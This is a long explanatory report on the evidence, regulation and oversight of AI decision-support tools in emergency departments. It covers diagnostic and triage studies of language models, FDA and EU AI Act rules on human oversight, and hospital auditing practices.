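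The number of extra scans is also uncertain because the questionnaire had no option for physicians to say that the AI had made them order a CT. About 30% of the answers were inconsistent. For example, a physician might report a pneumothorax and then say that the AI had made her drop a scan she had never requested. When Cırıl and colleagues excluded these answers, the overall increase shrank from 18.6 to 5.1 points, and the increase in patients without a pneumothorax almost disappeared.

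That last difference would matter a great deal in a hospital, where far fewer than half of chest X-rays show a pneumothorax. Suppose that one in 100 does. Based on the full results, 1,000 X-rays would lead to about three extra scans in patients with a pneumothorax and 56 in patients without one. Based on the consistent answers only, the 56 would fall to about three. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the study whether to expect a few unnecessary scans or many.

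Trials of other software that advises on imaging have not settled how it affects CT use either. Cırıl and colleagues cite a study at five centres in which such a tool reduced scans by 6% to 10% among doctors who ordered many and slightly increased them among those who ordered few. A randomised trial in Calgary found no significant effect.

The Turkish study also included only X-rays that the AI had read correctly, so it could not show what happens when the software marks a healthy lung or misses a small pneumothorax. Cırıl and colleagues cite an evaluation of commercial products in which sensitivity for small pneumothoraces ranged from 9% to more than 85%. With a product at the bottom of that range, an unmarked X-ray is almost no evidence against a small pneumothorax, but a tired doctor on a night shift could easily take it as an all-clear.

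## Language models in the emergency department

A large language model can work from whatever staff have typed about a patient and suggest any diagnosis or treatment, whereas software that reads chest X-rays or predicts sepsis does only the task it was built for. This range is useful in an emergency department, where patients can arrive with almost any condition. Much of the evidence about these models comes from written cases, such as those in Qazi's trials. More recently, researchers have tested them on the records of real emergency patients, and a few hospitals have let doctors use them during shifts.

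### Seventy-six patients in Boston

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) reports the best-known test. It used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 model listed possible diagnoses for each patient at three stages, using only what staff had written by then. Two physicians made their own lists from the same text. Two other physicians then scored the top five diagnoses on each list without knowing whether the model or a physician had written it.

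This table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded for 51 patients and the physicians for 42 and 38. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission, when the better physician was only two patients behind. The other physician was furthest behind at the middle stage. It makes sense that o1's advantage over the better physician was clearest early on, because a few vital signs and a nurse's note fit many diseases, and a model that can recall all of them has an advantage until test results start ruling some out.

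The blinding worked well. A second language model rewrote every list in the same style, and one scorer couldn't tell who had written 84% of the lists, while the other said the same of 94%. The scorers often disagreed on what counted as close, and gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before they settled their differences.

*In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, an NPR story republished by KIOS, describes one of the patients, who had a pulmonary embolism and improved at first but then got worse. The medical team suspected that the drug was failing. The model picked out a history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, and correctly suggested that lupus was the cause. A busy doctor can easily overlook such a detail in a long record.

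### What the comparison leaves out

The headline about "ER doctors" is misleading because the two physicians specialised in internal medicine, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). Emergency physicians work from triage notes every day and might have done better at triage. Two doctors are also a very small sample. At admission, their scores differed by nine percentage points, about three times the gap between o1 and the better of them.

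Every patient in the study was admitted to a general medical ward or medical intensive care. The sample therefore leaves out people whom doctors sent home, some of whom may have had a serious illness that nobody recognised. It also leaves out injured patients who went to surgery, as the motorcyclist might. Because all the patients were ill enough to need a bed, the study provides little evidence of how often o1 would suspect a serious illness in someone with a minor one.

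The model also relied on work that clinicians had already done. The triage record included the nurse's provisional diagnosis, and the second-stage record included the emergency doctor's examination and reasoning. Everett's trial suggested that a doctor's own answer can influence a language model's analysis, so o1's lists were not fully independent second opinions. The physicians in the comparison had the same text, which made the comparison fair but meant they could not see, as a doctor at the bedside would, that a man was sweating and clutching his chest.

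The scoring gives credit for naming the disease, which is only part of an emergency doctor's job. If a patient collapses with chest pain from an aortic dissection, a list with that diagnosis in fifth place gets full marks, but a doctor who reads only the first line could still give a drug that kills the patient. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next, and they call the experiment a proof of concept.

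Another part of their paper is more relevant to emergency teams. For 18 teaching cases, they measured the proportion of diagnoses a doctor must not miss that appeared on the first list. The median for o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4, senior physicians or trainees. With so few cases, they could have missed a real advantage, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that diagnoses better overall also catches more of the dangerous conditions.

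No doctor saw o1's lists while treating these patients, so the study could not measure how the lists would affect doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes. The model was also out of date by the time the paper appeared. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better, which is likely, but a better score on the same test would not show those effects either.

The study's claims became more modest between versions, and the word "superhuman" disappeared from the title. Some reactions were less cautious. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the head of a medical AI company thinks it borders on "malpractice" for doctors not to ask the latest models for a second opinion. The charge would be fair only if doctors who asked made better decisions, which the study did not test. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in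 New York, told NPR that the open question is "how the heck do you introduce it into clinical workflows" in a way that improves care.

### SHAKED on the shop floor

There is little evidence on language models that advise clinicians in the emergency department. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, found that most AI systems in emergency departments used methods such as random forests. The few language models it covers include older types such as BERT, which developers typically use to turn notes into predictions rather than to write advice.

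*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in Nature Medicine in August, reports one of the first live tests of decision support based on language models. It evaluated SHAKED, a system from Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel, that combines several large language models. According to ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), SHAKED analyses each patient's data in real time, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and identifies unusual cases within seconds.

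The detailed results here come from Yesil (2026), *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, a secondary account whose figures have not been checked against the paper itself. The study followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two emergency units that ran side by side, only one of which had SHAKED. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. The researchers detected no adverse events.

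Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units (p = 0.99). Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but that could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Each group had only one unit, so even a clear difference might have come from the staff or the mix of patients.

A month before the paper appeared, SHAKED's developers claimed much larger effects. They told ynetnews that in six months of use it had cut admission time by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. Those figures cover a longer period and may measure something different, so they do not necessarily contradict the study. But the study is better evidence because it used a comparison unit working at the same time, while these figures come from the product's own developers.

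Doctors' use of SHAKED also fell, from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Each extra hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% CI 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 27% chance after three hours and a 9% chance after seven.

Doctors used SHAKED less late in a shift, and less in the fourth week than in the first. Yesil attributes both declines to fatigue, but shifts do not get longer over a month, so tiredness late in a shift can't by itself explain the second decline. The novelty may have worn off. Doctors may also have found that the advice, even if appropriate, was usually what they already planned to do, in which case not opening SHAKED was sensible.

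The fall within shifts may have causes other than fatigue. Late in a shift, for example, a doctor may mostly be finishing with patients she already knows. But if fatigue is the cause, the problem is serious, because tired doctors would be getting the least help when they are probably most likely to make mistakes.

The odds of using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98, 95% CI 1.58 to 5.63). Yesil thinks doctors saved it for complex decisions. Doctors may also have used it more for these consultations because arranging a scan put them at a computer with a moment to spare.

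Yesil gives no figures on whether doctors' diagnoses improved. Syfrah's *NCT06902675*, a copy of a registry entry, describes a study that would measure this for a language model system in Rambam's emergency department. The study would also compare the system's recommendations with what happened to past patients.

SHAKED's developer, Shahar Shelly, warns that doctors who use the system heavily may gradually lose the ability to think without help (Shahaf, 2026, *בני אדם טועים יותר*, "Humans make more mistakes"). Shelly proposes that the system leave one step of each decision for the doctor to complete. This resembles cognitive forcing and would add the same delay. It could also give tired doctors another reason not to open the software.

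### Why no detected harm is weak reassurance

Nature Medicine's summary of *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes SHAKED's integration as safe. That is reasonable given that no adverse events were detected in four weeks, but the study was too small to rule out rare harms.

The true rate of harm could be well above zero even though no harm was seen. In such cases, dividing three by the number of patients gives an approximate upper limit on the rate. If half of the 1,138 patients were in the unit with SHAKED, or about 570 people, the limit is about one in 190. If doctors opened SHAKED for only half of those patients, the limit rises to about one in 95. Low use therefore weakens the evidence of safety, because SHAKED could not have misled doctors who did not open it. At a rate of one in 190, a department that used SHAKED for all of its 200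 patients a day could harm about one patient a day.

The review of outputs has the same weakness. If one in 100 reviewed outputs is inappropriate, the true share could be as high as about 5%, or ten patients a day in the same department. Most of those outputs might do no harm because a doctor can reject them, but in Qazi's trials some wrong advice misled even trained physicians who had time to think.

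Harm from advice is also hard to recognise. Unlike an allergic reaction to a drug, a missed diagnosis may not come to light until a week later, at another hospital. Doctors also miss diagnoses without software, so researchers have to compare the rates with and without it. If 1% of patients suffer a serious missed diagnosis in ordinary care and the software raises this to 1.5%, a study would need roughly 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, even if it found every case.

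### A randomised trial in Kenya

A much larger trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often see patients without a senior colleague to ask. About half of those in the trial had AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to check their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. They did not have to open it or ask it anything.

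The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were lower with AI Consult, but the difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% CI 0.55 to 1.08).

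The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If clinics with more AI patients also had more treatment failures for other reasons, the raw figures would make the software look worse than it was. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more.

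Clinical officers with AI Consult wrote clearly better notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and rated these officers' treatment plans higher (odds ratio 1.71, 95% CI 1.25 to 2.34), along with their diagnoses. Better plans might improve patients' health by an amount the trial was too small to detect, since it could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures. But officers could copy the software's suggestions into the record, so some plans may have improved more than the care patients received. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little room for better plans to help.

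Experts judged 92% of 1,000 outputs with red signals, which mark serious warnings, to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of these visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified only 28% of the time. Since most of the advice was sound, this suggests that officers more often relied on it too little than too much.

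No serious adverse event seemed to be related to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues call the software safe in their abstract, but they also warn that finding no difference between the groups does not show that care with it is as safe as care without it. Simulations run after the first results suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

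The trial is weaker evidence about emergencies than its size suggests, because it excluded anyone who needed immediate stabilisation or referral. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes, about 60% of patients had a fever or an infection, and only 1.5% were over 55. Clinic patients can usually come back if their first treatment fails, but a bleeding patient may not get a second treatment, so the software's effects in an emergency department could be larger, whether good or bad. Emergency doctors also tend to have senior colleagues nearby and more training than clinical officers, so the software has less to add.

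AI Consult might solve the problem that SHAKED had because its advice appears automatically, so a tired doctor does not have to remember to open it. But in the hospital studies that Born and colleagues reviewed, unrequested alerts that arrived before a diagnosis rarely helped. A signal that stays green unless something is wrong is less intrusive than most alerts, so it would be worth testing in an emergency department. It would also have to work before the doctor has written her notes, because in a resuscitation she often writes them after the important decisions.

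### Sorting patients by urgency

Triage usually means assigning a patient one of five levels, which seems easier than making a diagnosis. Healthcare Dive reported in 2024 that a language model shown the histories of two emergency patients picked the sicker one 89% of the time, about as often as a physician. But guessing would be right half the time, and a triage nurse has to assign each patient a level without a second patient for comparison.

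Language models do worse on the full task. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) compared each model's urgency level with the nurse's, using the records of 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. A disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

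The results ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only one approach, which led the model through the decision step by step, came close to the agreement reported between human triage staff. The instructions seemed to matter more than the choice or size of model. Structured instructions also helped in Yan's stroke study.

The models were also overconfident. Depending on the model, stated confidence differed from actual agreement with the nurses by an average of 10 to 36 percentage points. When Benning and colleagues tested whether the models repeated their answers, the output varied substantially in 23% of cases. A nurse who asked twice about an unchanged patient might therefore see the patient move up or down the queue. Software could query the model several times and flag patients for whom the answers differ, but this would miss any mistake the model repeats each time.

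Agreement with nurses is an imperfect standard, because recognising an emergency the nurse had missed would lower a model's score and copying nurses' usual mistakes would raise it. The sample also included no patients who arrived by ambulance, so it contained fewer of the most urgent cases than a whole department would. The German results are a good reason not to let a language model set triage levels alone, but they do not show whether nurses would do better or worse with its advice. Taylor and colleagues studied that question for another triage tool, as Xi (2026) also reports in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*.

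### How one phrase can move a patient down the queue

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment in which Philip Jarrett and colleagues looked at what later happened to patients, to avoid relying on nurses' judgement. The researchers took records from two American hospitals and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, although only one of each pair later got worse. They asked several language models which patient should go first, then added a single detail to the record of the patient who would get worse and asked again.

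When the records were neutral, the models chose the right patient well over half the time. Describing that patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department made every model do worse on both hospitals' records. This description switched the choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%.

Such details may carry real information. If frequent visitors are less likely to deteriorate than other patients who look equally sick, a model that gives them lower priority may be right on average. The experiment, as Alexander describes it, could not show how often lower priority was correct, because the researchers added the detail to patients they already knew would get worse.

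That objection does not explain the effect of wording. The researchers also expressed the same idea in two ways, for example calling someone an established patient with several chronic conditions or using a stigmatising label. The stigmatising version did more harm in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. A change of tone adds no information about how sick the patient is, so it should not affect who goes first.

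Adding a patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift in the models' output. This is reassuring, but it applies only to the models and records tested. An earlier study found racial and gender bias in GPT-4's diagnoses and care plans for written cases.

Staff often take frequent visitors and psychiatric patients less seriously too, so a nurse reading the same note might make the same mistake. Alexander gives no comparable figure for nurses. But software can carry one person's dismissive remark into later decisions. Suppose a doctor writes "frequent flyer, here again with chest pain" on a woman's record. Months later, a nurse who has never met her sees that the model has ranked her as less urgent and takes the ranking as independent evidence, when it partly reflects the doctor's remark.

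The experiment compared two patients at a time, while a real waiting room may hold 40. Results also varied widely between models, so a hospital cannot assume that its own software has the same fault or is free of it. Jarrett and colleagues recommend that each hospital test a triage model against the outcomes of its past patients before using it. The wording test is fairly simple to repeat because it needs only old records and a few changed phrases, and it puts no patient at risk.

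## What human oversight can do when time is short

Hospitals and software companies often answer concerns about wrong advice by pointing out that a clinician makes the final decision. This arrangement, known as keeping a "human in the loop", faces a simple objection in an emergency:

1. A clinician protects the patient from wrong advice through independent review, which means checking the basis for the advice before acting on it.
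2. Independent review takes time.
3. Time-critical decisions leave too little time for it.
4. A clinician's presence is therefore not a safeguard by itself.

The argument is largely right, but each of its three premises has exceptions, and hospitals can make use of them.

### Catching a mistake without a review

A clinician can reject wrong advice without checking its basis if it conflicts with what she already thinks. In the trauma experiment, wrong recommendations rarely misled clinicians because most had already made up their minds, but this also limited the benefit of correct recommendations.

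This protection disappears when the doctor has no view of her own yet, or when she and the software make the same mistake.

### Moving the review away from the bedside

Clinicians can do some of the review before a shift. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends that companies give clinicians four kinds of information so that they can independently review the software's recommendations: the software's purpose and intended patients; the data it needs; how developers built and tested it; and relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data. A trauma leader could read the first three in advance.

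If she learns that developers never tested a bleeding model on people who take blood thinners, her team can agree in advance to disregard a low score for those patients. But reviewing the tool beforehand doesn't check its answer for the motorcyclist, and she could not know that someone would type his blood pressure as 120 instead of 70. General preparation may not be enough either, since wrong advice misled some of the trained physicians in Qazi's first trial.

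A second team member could check the recommendation while the leader treats the patient. If each of them would miss 40% of wrong recommendations and they judge independently, both would miss only 16%. If both read the recommendation first and find it convincing for the same reason, they may miss nearly the same ones, and the second check will add little. The second person should therefore examine the patient before looking at the screen. As with the nurses who review sepsis alerts, this works only where somebody is free to do it.

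### How quick a check has to be

Whether there is time for a human check depends on how long the check takes and how many mistakes it catches. Suppose software recommends the wrong treatment for 5% of patients, and that treatment raises their risk of death by 20 percentage points. A check that catches 60% of these mistakes prevents six deaths per 1,000 patients. If each minute of delay causes ten deaths per 1,000, a one-minute check does more harm than good. A ten-second check that catches just as many mistakes causes fewer than two deaths, so it is worth doing.

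A doctor who skips the slow check in this example is not being careless. The designer could make a faster check possible, for example by having the software show which side of the chest may have trapped air. No examination can confirm a prediction of massive transfusion, but she can still check that the software has the right blood pressure while the blood bank gets ready.

These exceptions show that oversight can work in an emergency if someone has prepared for it and the team can check the advice in seconds, but not that a clinician's presence alone is enough.

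### The exemption in United States law

American law uses a version of this argument to decide which software the FDA regulates. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without the FDA's permission. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's current guidance, gives the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

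1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
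4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Software that reads chest X-rays or continuous monitor signals fails the first criterion no matter how much time the doctor has. The doctor's available time therefore matters most for software that uses notes, laboratory results and occasional vital signs, including many uses of language models.

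The FDA first set out a broad exclusion for time-critical software in its final guidance of September 2022. According to Innolitics, the agency interpreted the third criterion to cover only software that was "not intended to support time-critical decision-making". The agency reasoned that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. On this view, the software would direct the clinician's judgement rather than support it.

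Lawyers objected that Congress had written no such rule. In *Legal expert*, Al-Faruque (2022) quotes Jeffrey Senger, a former acting chief counsel at the FDA, who said that the agency "came up with that all on their own". Senger also pointed out that all decision support involves automation, so a concern about automation bias could count against all of it. Bradley Merrill Thompson, another lawyer, thought the FDA must have a low opinion of doctors if it believed software could direct them. The experiments on wrong advice partly support the FDA, because they show that advice can mislead doctors who remain free to reject it.

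### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 that dropped time-critical decisions from its list of exclusions under the third criterion. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reported that the old wording remained in at least one place and suggested that this might be an oversight. It was an oversight, and on 29 January the FDA deleted the leftover references from its discussion of the criterion. The FDA's web page for the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), still listed the January text as final in September.

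Law firms disagree about how much the FDA's approach has changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without prior review. Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach to time-critical software remains the same.

The current text supports Covington's reading. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA still says that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. The 2022 guidance contained almost the same sentence. The revision therefore removed only one of two barriers. Software that fails any criterion remains a device. The FDA also moved its passage on automation bias to the fourth criterion.

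McDermott Will & Schulte are right that the FDA relaxed other rules. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. But the FDA's own examples show that this leniency stops where urgency begins:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA continues to regulate |
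|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

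The FDA also lists as devices software that detects sepsis or stroke from patient information and raises an alarm, and software that advises whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. Its explanations for these examples still refer to "Criterion 3 or 4", which is partly why Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says that the analysis of time-critical software now covers both criteria.

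The FDA has never defined "time-critical", as Covington points out. The agency's examples include software that uses information such as daily heart rate to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care. A doctor may have hours to look into that prediction, so the FDA's category includes some decisions that leave time for independent review. The category can also miss urgent uses, because the criteria concern what the software is for. A doctor in a resuscitation room can still open a search tool that the company describes as unsuitable for urgent decisions.

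### The 2004 paper

The FDA states as fact that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action. It cites only a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings on automation bias in time-critical decision support, published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Cooley objects that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones and that physicians make time-sensitive decisions throughout their work.

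Conflicting results from later experiments are a stronger objection to the paper than its age, since human attention changes more slowly than technology. Time pressure modestly increased the AI's influence on Rosbach's pathology experts, but it made Cao's participants less likely to follow advice that arrived after they had answered. The evidence does not justify an unqualified claim that automation bias rises with urgency.

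The FDA's conclusion can be justified without that statement. The fourth criterion requires that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation. If she has no time to do so, the software fails the criterion, whether she would have followed the advice blindly or ignored it. Basing the rule on this criterion also weakens Senger's objection. Congress did not mention urgency, but it did require that software enable independent review, and enabling a review is of little use if nobody has time to do it.

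The rule would be harder to justify for software whose advice clinicians can check in a few seconds. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that their software meets the fourth criterion, and that they may use approaches other than the ones it recommends. The guidance is not legally binding, so a company could run a timed test with emergency staff and argue that its product qualifies, though the current wording does little to encourage this.

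### Oversight under the EU AI Act

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review advice can take software out of device regulation. In the EU, by contrast, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk under draft European Commission guidelines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Every high-risk system must have human oversight.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that triage emergency patients. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines expressly cite AI that prioritises patients in an emergency department, even if it performs no formal clinical assessment. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems under the AI Act*, software can also count as high-risk because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body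 must assess.

European Commission's *Article 14* gives the oversight duty in full. Companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
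- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Nothing on this list guarantees the overseer any time. A trauma leader may understand automation bias and have the right to override a recommendation, yet have only ten seconds to decide whether to do so. A stop button does not help her if she cannot tell that the output is wrong. The article does require oversight measures that suit the "context of use", and a regulator could reasonably interpret this to mean that an emergency tool needs checks that fit the time available, but that requirement is not explicit in the article.

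Another weakness, according to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, is that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The paper also questions how well authorities could enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias. In an emergency department, the hospital sets much of the context by deciding how many nurses are on duty and how many patients each doctor sees. A company can warn about over-reliance in its manual, but it does not control these decisions, which affect how much time doctors have.

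Article 14 contains one stronger safeguard, which applies to certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing. The rule doesn't cover emergency triage, where it would often be unworkable, but a department could adopt it for the few risky decisions that leave time for a second opinion.

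These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The EU postponed them by amending the AI Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing products were late (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The previous general date was 2 August 2026.

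Under the same amendment, hospitals no longer have to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough, but they must take measures to support that understanding.

### What device clearance leaves untested

If a doctor has no time to check a recommendation, it seems sensible for a regulator to check the software beforehand. The FDA's rule does this in practice, and it helps because a regulator can examine the training data, demand tests in different groups of patients and refuse to authorise a poor product. But the regulator can't check the answer the software gives for the motorcyclist, and it usually learns little about what his trauma leader will do with that answer.

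Many devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For diagnostic software, the evidence is often accuracy on stored cases. Some companies also compare doctors' readings of scans with and without the software, but the doctors read stored scans in a quiet room, so these comparisons don't show how the software performs when a doctor is treating a patient whose blood pressure is falling. The analysis reported by HealthDay found that evaluations of clinical effectiveness are very rare.

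Two products with identical accuracy can have very different effects. Suppose each is right in 90% of cases, and doctors do equally well with both when the advice is right. When it is wrong, doctors reach the right decision 50% of the time with the first product, which shows them something to check, and 20% of the time with the second. The second product would lead to about 300 more wrong decisions per 10,000 patients, a difference that a test of the software alone would miss.

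The phrase "human in the loop" therefore describes the clinician's role but is poor evidence of safety. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is looking over the AI's output. A company that relies on clinicians as a safeguard should be able to say what share of the software's mistakes they catch in the time they actually have, and how much correct advice they reject. The second figure is needed because a clinician who ignores everything the software recommends will also avoid all of its mistakes.

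### Who is liable

The FDA's guidance and Article 14 do not determine who must compensate a patient harmed by wrong advice. The law varies between countries, but negligence cases commonly depend on whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have in the same circumstances. Under that standard, a doctor is not automatically cleared of negligence for following the computer's advice, or automatically negligent for overriding it. The circumstances include the emergency, so a court should not expect the kind of review that would be normal in a clinic.

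A doctor who fears being sued, as some clinicians in the trauma experiment did, might follow advice she doubts. If she overrides a correct recommendation and the patient dies, the record may show that the software had recommended the right treatment, whereas if she follows a wrong recommendation, she can at least argue that other doctors would have trusted the same product.

Responsibility may extend beyond the doctor. A patient might argue that the company sold a defective product, or that the hospital bought unsuitable software, ignored warnings about it or left too few staff to use it safely. These arguments matter because the company and the hospital had months to find a fault that the doctor had seconds to notice. Holding the doctor legally responsible for oversight she had no means to carry out would blame the person least able to prevent the harm.

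A hospital can reduce the problem by keeping an exact record of what was on the screen and when, and by telling staff in writing that they may override the software. It should be careful about requiring reasons for an override, because if overriding takes 20 seconds of typing and accepting takes one click, the form encourages doctors to accept. Doctors can record their reasons after the patient is stable.

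### What a hospital can do between emergencies

Before and after an emergency, hospitals can do much of the slow checking that a trauma leader cannot do during it. The evidence for the measures below varies in quality. Most of it is about whether they find problems, and much less is about whether patients do better as a result.

The case for a silent trial is the strongest, because the Epic sepsis models performed so differently from one hospital to another. A trial on a hospital's own patients can reveal such differences before anyone acts on an output. For emergency software, the hospital should also compare the time each output would have appeared with the time the team made its decision. But staff do not see the outputs during the trial, so it cannot show how well they would oversee the software.

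Audits can begin to answer that question once the software is live, if they cover accepted recommendations as well as overrides. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and staff reject 40 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. A review of all 130 overrides would show that staff were mistaken in more than two thirds of them, and the hospital might conclude that staff should trust the software more. But the review would miss the 60 wrong recommendations that staff followed. Reviewing a random sample of 50 accepted recommendations would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of them.

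In a third group of cases, the software raised no alert, so there is no recommendation to review. The hospital has to find these cases from outcomes, for example by listing every patient who needed emergency surgery within a day and checking what the software showed. Where possible, reviewers should judge the original decision without knowing the outcome, because a bad result makes almost any decision look worse.

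There is reasonable evidence that audits produce useful findings. The expert review in the Kenyan trial pointed to under-reliance that the main results could not show, and the observer in Leipzig recorded which of TraumaFlow's prompts the teams had skipped. But both reviews were part of research projects, and a busy department would need to set aside staff time to do the same. The falling use of SHAKED suggests that the department should also track how often doctors open the software.

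Incident reports are cheaper but catch fewer problems. They depend on someone noticing that software contributed to a mistake, and a doctor who followed convincing advice may never suspect it. A useful report records the software's version, the patient data it had, what it displayed and what the team did next. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that companies providing high-risk AI in the EU will have to monitor their products after sale. This monitoring will work better if hospitals pass on reports this detailed. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because a rise may mean only that staff have become better at noticing problems.

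Software can also change after a hospital has tested it. A company may replace the language model behind a familiar screen, and doctors will carry their trust in the old version over to the new one. The hospital could require notice of every update, run the new version on a fixed set of its own past cases, and compare its answers with the old version's. It should look at individual changes as well as the average, since an update could improve overall accuracy while making the software worse at recognising aortic dissection. For a large change, it could repeat the silent trial. The two Epic models show that versions can behave very differently, but this is only indirect support for any particular update rule.

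The rule for switching software off is supported only by argument, though a good one. Without an agreed limit, people tend to explain away each bad week. Suppose a hospital expects 25% of its alerts to be correct, and only three of the last 40 were. If the alerts were still 25% accurate, a result that bad would occur by chance in about one in 200 such batches, so the hospital should investigate and may need to suspend the alerts while it does. The hospital should act on a sudden fault, such as one patient's results appearing under another's name, without waiting for 40 alerts. The senior doctor or nurse on duty needs the authority to switch the software off at night, and the team needs to have practised working without it.
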